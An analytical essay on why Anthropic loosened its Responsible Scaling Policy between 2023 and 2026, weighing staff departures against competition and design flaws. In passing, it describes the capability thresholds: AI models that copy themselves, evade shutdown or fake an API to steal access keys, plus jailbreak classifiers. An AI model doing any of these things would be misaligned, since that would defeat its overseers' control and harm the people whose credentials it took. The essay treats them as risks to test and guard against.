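# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy revisions and the question of whether safety staff departures explain them

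## What the policy promised in 2023 and who can change it

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, uses to manage catastrophic risk from its own models. It covers how Anthropic tests new models for dangerous abilities, how well it must protect them against theft and misuse, and when it must hold off on further training or release. "Scaling" here means making AI systems more capable, whether with more computing power or better algorithms. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023 and followed a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and the non-profit evaluator ARC Evals (now METR) were developing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for later regulation, including California's SB-53 and the EU AI Act.

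Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, and some of the revisions loosened its commitments. The company kept most of its safety leaders through 2025, which makes the loosening harder to attribute to the departure of people who defended the stricter rules. Testing that explanation requires knowing what the first version obliged the company to do and who could change it.

### How the rules worked

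The RSP began as a set of if-then rules. If a model reached a specified dangerous ability, specified safeguards had to be in place before training or deployment could continue. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) limited these rules to catastrophes that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it, with a death toll in the thousands or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic was concerned that people might misuse a model, for example to build a biological weapon, or that a model might act on its own in ways its designers never intended.

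The safeguards fell into two groups. Containment measures dealt with the risk of possessing a dangerous model even if no one used it, because a thief could steal its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Anthropic had to have these measures ready before it trained such a model. Deployment measures dealt with the risk of people using the model, including the company's own staff, and had to be ready before that use began.

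Anthropic arranged both groups into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. In 2023 the term referred to both the safeguards and the models that needed them. ASL-1 covered systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program, and required nothing.

Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. A model at this level shows early signs of dangerous ability. It might offer information about bioweapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. Most of the ASL-2 measures were things Anthropic already did or had promised the White House that July: publishing a description of each significant new model, enforcing a usage policy, training models to refuse harmful requests and protecting the weights against opportunistic attackers.

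The more demanding promises applied to ASL-3 models. A model qualified as ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The test for the second criterion was whether the model could pass at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, with one success in ten attempts counting as passing a task. The five sample tasks included setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface to steal access keys. Anthropic also counted any ability that further work could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model whose safety training made it refuse could still qualify, because a thief could remove that training cheaply.

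Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights so that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them and theft would be expensive for states. It could deploy the model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe. In its announcement, Anthropic contrasted this requirement with merely committing to run such tests. The company expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

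In a footnote, Anthropic also said it would measure a model's risk against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models. It therefore could not treat a dangerous Claude model as acceptable on the grounds that a competitor's model was also dangerous.

### The pause and the missing fourth level

These rules led Anthropic to commit to pausing scaling, or delaying deployment, whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to comply with the safeguards. The announcement used softer wording, saying that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause, but Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP. In Version 1.0, Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible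 Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risk at acceptable levels.

Version 1.0 had no rules for ASL-4, only guesses that such a model might be the primary source of national security risk in a major area, or might be able to replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world. Anthropic thought that safety measures written so far ahead "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". Instead, it made what it called an iterative commitment to define ASL-4 and the tests for it by the time it reached ASL-3, to define ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models, and so on. This promise mattered because the pause could bind a future model only if Anthropic had defined the next level before the model reached it.

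### Effective compute, the testing interval and the 6x buffer

Version 1.0 included a testing schedule so that Anthropic would notice when a model reached a threshold at which it had to stop. Anthropic would test a model for next-level abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run, and every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which can make a model more capable after its main training has finished.

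Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. Training methods improve, so the same amount of calculation produces a better model each year, and raw compute understates progress. Effective compute, which corrects for this, is roughly the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same ability without the improved methods. Version 2.2 defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as a gain in performance equal to multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. A model trained with twice the compute, using methods twice as efficient, counts as a fourfold increase and is due for testing.

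The tests were also meant to trigger before a model became dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6x, deliberately larger than the 4x gap between tests. If a dangerous ability appears at effective compute D, a 6x buffer means the warning test triggers at D/6. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one check and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next, to 4 × D/6, or two thirds of D. It then triggers the test while still below the danger level. With a buffer of only 4x, a model that just missed the trigger could have reached D by the next check.

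This arithmetic assumes that testers can estimate where D lies, and that ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. Anthropic acknowledged that the first assumption was shaky. It called the design of such tests a nascent area of research and accepted that nobody could yet determine the true upper limit of what a model can do.

If a model triggered a test and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would put them into effect and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and study the model. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume until it had defined that level in the policy and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold for that level, Anthropic would immediately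 lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Updating the policy was therefore an ordinary part of following it. Anthropic warned in its announcement that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary". Eight revisions are not by themselves a sign of retreat, and each has to be judged by what it changed.

### Who can change the policy

Version 1.0 required the board of directors to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), Anthropic's outside oversight body. It did not name anyone as the proposer. The current procedure, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is more specific:

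1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for implementing the policy, propose a change.
2. The board consults the LTBT.
3. The board decides whether to approve the change.
4. Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the date it takes effect, and records the differences in a changelog.

The trust has a say in this procedure but no veto. Its trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) noted when the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined them in July 2026. The trust has more power indirectly, because it can generally elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned share offering. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) counted seven board seats in October 2026. Four were for the trust to fill,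 and one of those was vacant. On that account, the chief executive helps to propose a revision, votes on it as a director and can break a tie.

The trust may not restrain the company much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who later reviewed Anthropic's 2023 announcement, pointed out that the trust had shrunk from five members to three, none with technical expertise in AI, and had appointed one director when it could have appointed three. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the share-offering documents that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

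Greenblatt's sharper criticism was that Anthropic can revise the policy to ask for weaker safeguards, so the duty to pause lasts only until the company changes the text. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky did not dispute this when version 3.0 came out. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he wrote that the company had always been able to revise the RSP, and that the text had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

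Version 1.0, published in 2023, allowed a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary commercial rivals with weaker safeguards do not fit that description. Anthropic would also have had to consult government authorities first and, as far as possible, make its case in public. The general power to amend the policy was there from the start and did not carry these conditions.

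### The Responsible Scaling Officer

In version 1.0 the RSO had a fairly narrow job: making sure the company carried out its commitments, and reporting to the board and the LTBT every quarter, with any deficiencies spelled out. Anthropic expanded the role in October 2024. By version 2.2, in force from May 2025, the RSO had seven listed duties:

- proposing updates to the policy to the board, as needed
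- approving training and deployment decisions on the basis of the capability and safeguard assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing implementation, including whether it has enough resources
- receiving and addressing reports of possible noncompliance
- promptly telling the board about noncompliance that poses a material risk
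- making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies

Version 3.4 keeps six of these. The duty to alert the board now falls on the company in general.

The same person can propose a change to a rule, interpret the current rule and, together with the chief executive, decide whether a model satisfies it. Other safety leaders may have great influence inside the company, but under the published procedure they have no formal role in amending the policy unless they are also directors or trustees.

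### The versions

| Version | Effective date |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026. Only three of the eight revisions fall between 2023 and 2025, the main period for testing the departure explanation.

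### What counts as weakening, and what counts as leaving

A change weakens a provision if it lets the company do something the earlier text forbade, or skip something it required. This definition covers only the company's obligations, not whether the change was wise or whether Anthropic behaved differently afterwards. For example, dropping a rule that wastes testers' time may be sensible, but it still counts as a weakening.

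The test applies to single provisions because one revision can weaken some and strengthen others. The October 2024 revision, for example, lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. Calling the whole document weaker or stronger would mean deciding how much each provision matters, and people who agree about every individual change can disagree about that.

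An exit means that a senior safety leader leaves the company, while a handover means that a post such as RSO passes to someone else and the former holder stays. The departure-driven explanation is about exits, since it claims that policies weaken because the people who defended them have left. After a handover, the former holder can no longer formally propose amendments but can still object to them within the company.

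If the record shows that provisions weakened when safety leaders had not left, then the policy can weaken without departures, though departures could still make weakening more likely or take it further.

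## The case that departures weaken safety policies

In May 2024 both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once. The team had studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI had pledged it a fifth of the company's computing power the year before. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, said as he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Jan Leike, the other leader, wrote in a statement reported by Fortune (2024) that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

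Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working there on the long-term risks of very capable AI remained by August. Goldman (2024) published his estimate in *Exodus at OpenAI*, but OpenAI did not confirm it.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP. It dropped a promise to run safety tests on models fine-tuned to perform better in risky areas such as bioengineering, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy with the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI loosened its written commitments after safety staff had left, which is the order of events we would expect if departures weaken safety policies.

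### Who makes the causal claim

Few people have said outright that departures cause policies to weaken. Most of those who raised concerns in 2024 treated the exits as evidence that something had already gone wrong. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for people like Sutskever and Leike to work on safety, so they would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its support for that work. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, likewise treated the departures as a sign of existing trouble, calling them a fire alarm.

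Commentators responded similarly when David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026. The researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) wrote that the public should take notice and act when someone like Robinson decides a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside".

Kokotajlo came closer to a causal claim, because he described how the departures and the sidelining of safety staff were affecting those who remained. A commenter on the post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024) went further and listed "the safety faction losing power" among the reasons OpenAI was doing less on safety. But a faction can lose power without its members leaving, and neither person was writing about the wording of a particular policy. The strongest case that departures weaken safety policies therefore rests on plausible ways a departure could change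 what a company writes in its policies.

### How a departure could weaken a policy

A departure weakens a safety policy most directly when the person who leaves could have blocked the change. OpenAI's board is the clearest example. In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days under pressure from investors and employees. People with technology and business backgrounds then replaced the mostly technical and academic directors who had removed him, and Sutskever lost his board seat (Fortune, 2024). Kokotajlo told Fortune that "there was no turning back after that."

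The power to block a decision comes with a position, however, so a person can lose it without leaving the company. Sutskever lost his vote six months before he left OpenAI. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from leading its Preparedness team to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Most of Anthropic's safety researchers have no formal role in amending the RSP, so their departure would not remove this kind of power to block changes.

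Departures can also remove the people who know why a rule exists. Anthropic's 6x safety buffer, for example, looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the reasoning behind it. If the people who know it leave, a manager who wants to save testing time will face weaker resistance. The danger is greater where few people know the rules. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

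Experts do not always favour the stricter rule, though. A specialist may be the first to see that a test measures nothing useful. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped the fine-tuning promise, and a company spokesperson said that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of preparedness after Mądry, was closely involved in preparing it.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) makes a more general argument. Members of an organisation in decline can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). The people who care most about quality are often the most willing to complain and also the first to leave. When leaving is easy, an organisation can lose the members who would have pushed it to recover.

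Kokotajlo's figures show how large this effect could be. If 20 of the original 30 safety staff would have objected to loosening a rule, and all 14 who left were among them, objectors would go from a two-thirds majority to a minority of six out of 16 without anyone changing their mind. Kokotajlo also warned of groupthink among those who stayed, because the majority's opinion and employees' own incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company. He thought this helped explain why AI companies conclude that it is good for humanity if they win the race.

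Hirschman argued that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave, so he did not assume that people who stay keep their influence. He discussed officials in the Johnson administration who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them. Similarly, a company could keep all its safety leaders and still stop listening to them.

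When a respected leader argues for months, loses and resigns, the remaining staff may also conclude that there is no point in objecting. Kokotajlo described people at OpenAI "individually giving up" and a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish research about the risks. OpenAI's exit agreements also discouraged former staff from explaining why they had left. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, reported that the agreements prohibited them from criticising the company for life. Altman said that a provision threatening former staff's equity was embarrassing and that the company had never used it.

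A public resignation can also strengthen dissent. *AISN #81* reported that public attention to AI risk surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Current staff endorsed Coxon's warning, according to Fortune (2026). Whether a departure silences or encourages the people who stay probably depends on how the person leaves and how the company responds.

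### Necessary, sufficient or more likely

"Departures weaken safety policies" could mean that policies weaken only if staff leave, that departures always weaken them, or that departures make weakening more likely. These claims lead to different predictions.

| Claim | A company with few exits | A company that also gains safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Exits are necessary: a policy weakens only if a senior safety leader has left | No weakening except after one of those exits | The same, since arrivals do not count as exits |
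| Exits are sufficient: whenever a senior safety leader leaves, the policy weakens | Weakening after each exit, and no prediction for other periods | Weakening after each exit, even if a new arrival fills the gap |
| Exits make weakening more likely | Less weakening than at a similar company with many exits, but not necessarily none | Less weakening still, if the new staff can do what the leavers did |

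The last claim is that a company is more likely to weaken its safety policy when safety staff have recently left than when they haven't, if other conditions are similar. Those conditions have to include competitive pressure and how close the company's models are to the policy's limits. A company might keep its staff and still loosen its rules because its models reached those limits sooner.

The claims about necessity and sufficiency also need a time limit. If any later revision counts as the result of an exit, exits will appear sufficient at almost any company that amends its policy often enough. If an exit from years earlier can explain any weakening, the claim that exits are necessary becomes almost impossible to refute. A reasonable test would be whether the person left while the company was drafting the change, or shortly before, and had defended the provision in question.

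Kokotajlo's account supports only the claim that departures make a company more likely to weaken its safety policies. He described departures shifting opinion and discouraging dissent, which could make a company more willing to loosen its rules but would not guarantee that it does. He also did not suggest that a company with a full safety team could never loosen a policy.

None of the three claims directly concerns new arrivals, so the predictions in the last column depend on how departures weaken safety policies. If the problem is lost expertise or lost dissent, hiring experienced safety researchers should help. People who have already resigned from one company over safety may be especially hard to ignore, because their threat to leave is credible. Leike, who joined Anthropic later in May 2024, is one such person. If the problem is the loss of someone who can block a change, hiring researchers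 does little unless they also gain a vote or the right to approve revisions.

### Whether the policy change causes the exit

Leike's statement popularised the idea that departures weaken safety policies, but it is also evidence against it, because the problems he described with priorities and computing power existed while he was still at OpenAI. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, put the Superalignment team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, compared with the 20% OpenAI had pledged. On those figures, OpenAI was falling far short of its promise before the team's leaders left, so their exit cannot have caused the shortfall. One commenter under *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* argued that the company's alignment staff were "already powerless" and that the resignations merely made this visible.

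Someone who thinks departures weaken safety policies can reply that the influence runs in both directions. A broken promise drives out the people who care about it, and their absence makes the next promise easier to break. OpenAI's Superalignment team fits this pattern. After its leaders left, the company dissolved the team, and nobody remained whose job was to claim the promised computing power. The reply is plausible, but if it is right, departures don't start the process. They would explain why a policy keeps weakening after the first broken promise, but something else would have to explain why that promise was broken.

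Public dates alone may not show whether a departure came before the plan to change a policy. Staff usually learn of a planned change before the public does, and some may resign because of it. The resignation would then appear first in the public record even though the plan had caused it. Establishing the order would take internal drafts or a clear account from the person who left, and the exit agreements at OpenAI made such accounts harder to get.

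### Whether something else causes both

A company may also start to put products ahead of safety, and that change may drive out safety staff and loosen the policy. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley served on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, so they had held the kind of power that could block such a change. They concluded in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024) that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". If they are right, keeping the right people in place would not be enough to protect a safety policy.

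Adler blamed competition when he announced that he had left OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), he described a "really bad equilibrium" in which even a company that wants to be responsible has to speed up because others can cut corners. Robinson criticized OpenAI's culture, saying that its sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Both men described conditions that existed while they still worked there.

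Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2026 that the world's largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic ranked first in the institute's index, with a C+. A retreat across several companies is easier to explain by a pressure they share than by each company separately losing key safety staff. Departures could still have contributed, since companies that lost more safety staff may have retreated further.

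The best reply is that commercial pressure has to act through people. On this account, it pushes out or sidelines those who defend the rules, and the rules then weaken because no one is left to defend them. The commenter who pointed to the safety faction's loss of power also blamed external incentives, including profit and OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, but thought events could have gone quite differently if the board had won its fight with Altman. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if one faction could drive out the other and then curtail its work, it had held the real power all along.

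The two accounts lead to different predictions about a company that faces the same pressure but keeps its safety leaders. Its policy should hold if departures are a necessary step between pressure and weakening, but will loosen anyway if they are only a side effect of the pressure. Anthropic is a useful case because, as Fortune noted, it had largely avoided the public resignations seen at OpenAI.

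## The case that competition, cost and design flaws drive revisions

Anthropic did not mention staff departures when it explained why it loosened the RSP. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced the implied promise to pause with public but non-binding goals. The company said that parts of the original design had not worked and that some requirements made sense only if competitors met them too. Critics offered a simpler explanation that, like Anthropic's, does not depend on departures: a company that writes its own rules will relax them once they become burdensome.

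### Goals that nobody checked for feasibility

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave the most detailed defence of it. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the general idea of such policies, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the RSP, and joined full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he takes significant responsibility for the change and says he always saw the 2023 text as a "v1".

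Karnofsky had wanted these policies to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about how dangerous AI systems were. He thought a company could do all of that without ever pausing on its own.

Karnofsky says the trouble began with how he and others chose the goals. They asked which safeguards would keep the risk from a given ability low, and wrote those down without checking whether a company could build them in time. He assumed that companies would push back on anything impossible, that some goals would prove easier than they looked, and that otherwise people would eventually "figure something out".

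The method worked where a goal was hard but reachable. ASL-3 required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Other teams then had to fit these into the company's products, handle customers' complaints about false alarms and rule on requests for exemptions. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something like the RSP, though he is unsure it was worth all the effort.

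Security went less well. The company concentrated on protecting model weights, in particular by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that it neglected duller work that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

People generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the corresponding abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection that fast without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it by about as much. The research organisation RAND called the strongest security standard "currently not possible" in a report that Anthropic cited.

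Staff could therefore try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where he would run faster trying for a personal record than trying for a world record.

### Pressure on the risk assessments

According to Karnofsky, the unreachable requirements also made it harder to judge the models. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, for weapons or for speeding up AI research, the RSP would have required the company to slow down or stop. That could have badly damaged the company, and he saw little public benefit in it. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

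A commenter called aysja thought this admission should count against the company. Aysja argued that we should doubt a company can govern itself if the prospect of a pause tempts it to understate risk. Removing the pause would leave the conflict between commercial success and safety in place, and that conflict will grow as models improve.

Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, like that people feel about admitting a mistake, not pressure from executives. This answers any charge that managers pressured the assessors, but it does not show that the assessments were sound. Anyone who accepts his description has some reason to trust Anthropic's borderline judgements from that period less.

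### The grey zone and the case against pausing alone

Anthropic had hoped reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. Karnofsky now thinks there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that risk is low but cannot convince outsiders that it is high.

His example is the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, when its argument that the risk was low had become too weak to rely on. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, while laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

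The grey zone is central to Karnofsky's case against Anthropic pausing unilaterally, whatever its rivals do. Supporters of the old commitment valued a pause partly as a warning. GovAI, for instance, thinks it would have been a credible signal that could have prompted collective action. Karnofsky expects that in today's political environment a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would probably help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leading company can most credibly propose that everyone slow down, and that the others are more likely to accept regulation if they don't expect to win.

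He believes a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. But he opposes promising one in advance, because its value would depend on the politics at the time and on who found the evidence convincing. He has little confidence that he could write those conditions into a rule.

One respondent objected that this misunderstands what a commitment is for, and compared the RSP to nuclear deterrence. A threat to retaliate is meant to prevent the first strike, so it can be worth making even if retaliating afterwards would do no good. Likewise, a credible promise to pause might have discouraged the race, even if pausing during one would achieve nothing. The respondent was not sure this would have worked. Rivals would have to want to avoid an Anthropic pause, and Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would see one as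 an opportunity.

The grey zone can also support the opposite conclusion. As aysja pointed out, if nobody can measure the risk well, no company knows which of its actions are safe. That seems a reason for firmer limits. Karnofsky disputes that stricter commitments are necessarily less reckless, because he thinks the flexible policy leaves Anthropic better able to reduce risk worldwide.

### Competitors and collective action

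Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. He told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz quotes both remarks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, along with Kaplan's assurance that Anthropic would match or exceed its competitors if they were all transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk. But Kaplan saw no sense in Anthropic withdrawing from research while others continued and it was adding no extra risk. Version 1.0 did not allow Anthropic to count risk this way, because its baseline excluded competitors' models.

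Anthropic's official position is that AI developers face a collective-action problem, in which all would be better off if they all held back, but any that holds back alone loses out. As GovAI summarises it, catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic slows down to build safeguards and the others do not, less responsible companies may take the lead, and Anthropic loses its ability to do safety research. Governments could solve the problem by imposing the same requirements on everyone. Anthropic had hoped they would, but found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

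GovAI accepts that the problem is real, but adds that if only strong regulation can solve it, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. I.M.J. McInnis, another of Karnofsky's respondents, complained that Anthropic treats political will as something it can't influence, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has disparaged the idea of a pause in his essays.

The argument also depends on Anthropic remaining more careful than the companies it is trying to stay ahead of. One commenter noted that a company can stop being cautious, and has done so if it moves as fast as its reckless rivals.

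Karnofsky's explanation differs from the company's. For him, the revision was "first and foremost" about fixing design flaws. He does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he thinks the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by 2026. He acknowledges that his colleagues give different accounts of what changed, which he attributes to their different understandings of the original goals. Which explanation is right affects when we should expect revisions, because competition could prompt one whenever rivals catch up, while a design flaw should prompt one only after someone has noticed it.

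### The critics' explanation

Many critics thought the reasons Anthropic gave mattered less than the pattern of AI companies breaking safety promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, wrote that when AI companies promise to do something safe and expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". He could recall one exception, when Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google with the promise of an ethics board. He added that Google then broke that promise.

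Ruben Bloom said Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that he could worry less because the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI abilities. After the company abandoned that position, its case for being safe rested on the RSP, which he said had now "caved" as well.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says he predicted the change. Employees told him that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. He thought this was unachievable, and told people to assume that Anthropic would change the ASL-4 security requirement before it had to meet it. He says nearly every employee he spoke to dismissed the idea, and many said he must be bad at thinking about computer security.

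Habryka and Karnofsky both believe the old RSP's highest requirements were out of reach. Habryka calls the policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, given what the company is trying to do. He would prefer that Anthropic stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but he does not think an ill-judged promise is a good reason to do so. He objects that Anthropic should never have published the policy and should answer for breaking it. The two disagree about whether dropping the requirements corrected an early mistake or broke a promise that had served its purpose.

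### Whether Anthropic presented the policy as binding

In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound the company to the mast. The phrase refers to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens.

His public example is a 2023 exchange in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment and said the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 its estimate was about zero.

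Hubinger says he was defending the clarity of the text and said nothing about whether Anthropic might change it, so the exchange does not support Habryka's point. Habryka replies that the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and that a rule the company can rewrite does not settle that question. Hubinger described the text accurately, but Habryka has the better reading of the exchange, since someone worried about a company's future conduct would naturally take Hubinger's answer as reassurance about it.

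Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, also considers the exchange a bad example, but he concedes that in 2023 and 2024 much of the original text, and many employees' statements, presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than version 3.0 does. He thought this reflected poor judgement and counted himself among those at fault.

Anthropic's official statements could also leave the impression that the pause commitment was binding. In *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, its notice of version 2.0, the company referred to "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. That sentence included no condition about competitors. GovAI concludes that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it.

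The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had gained from the stricter reading. He said the company and its staff used it to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and promote voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider tougher rules. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment but disputed the claim about regulation, saying the voluntary commitments were meant to show governments that such rules could work.

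Karnofsky says Anthropic is responsible for the impression people got, and he does not defend it. He says in defence that the policy always allowed revision and that he expected large revisions. He writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known people would treat loosening the policy as dishonourable. He guesses there is some truth in the claim that people relied on the promise in career decisions, but he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

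Karnofsky also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, since he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year. McInnis was not reassured, because the company can still change a promise even when doing so is inconvenient. Mowshowitz added that people's anger at broken commitments was what enforced them. If outsiders judged each revision only on its merits, as Karnofsky would like, Anthropic could break a commitment with few consequences whenever it had a plausible argument for doing so.

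Hubinger and Thomas had both helped to present the policy as a firm commitment, and both still worked at Anthropic when it changed. Thomas felt something like grief for the spirit of version 1.0 but thought version 3.0 was an improvement. Hubinger said the case for RSPs had depended on their turning into regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely. Departures cannot explain these changes of mind. Two employees who chose to comment publicly may not be typical, but they show that support for a strict rule can weaken inside a company even when its early supporters stay.

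### The financial-interest objection

One commenter was astonished that people could write so much about the revision without mentioning money. The commenter wrote that Dario Amodei was due to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and that Karnofsky was too, through his marriage. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder.

Karnofsky had answered a similar concern before he joined the company. He said he had a significant conflict of interest that was not going away, and that people would have to decide for themselves how to weigh it. He noted that he had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and argued that almost everything he advocated would, if anything, reduce the value of his wife's shares. That last argument is hard to apply to version 3.0, which removed a commitment that could have stopped Anthropic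 from training and selling new models.

Another commenter suggested that the incentive might influence people through their good intentions. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and by a rough estimate, such donations could raise annual spending on AI safety about tenfold. Someone who expected that might sincerely conclude that a successful share offering justified a softer policy.

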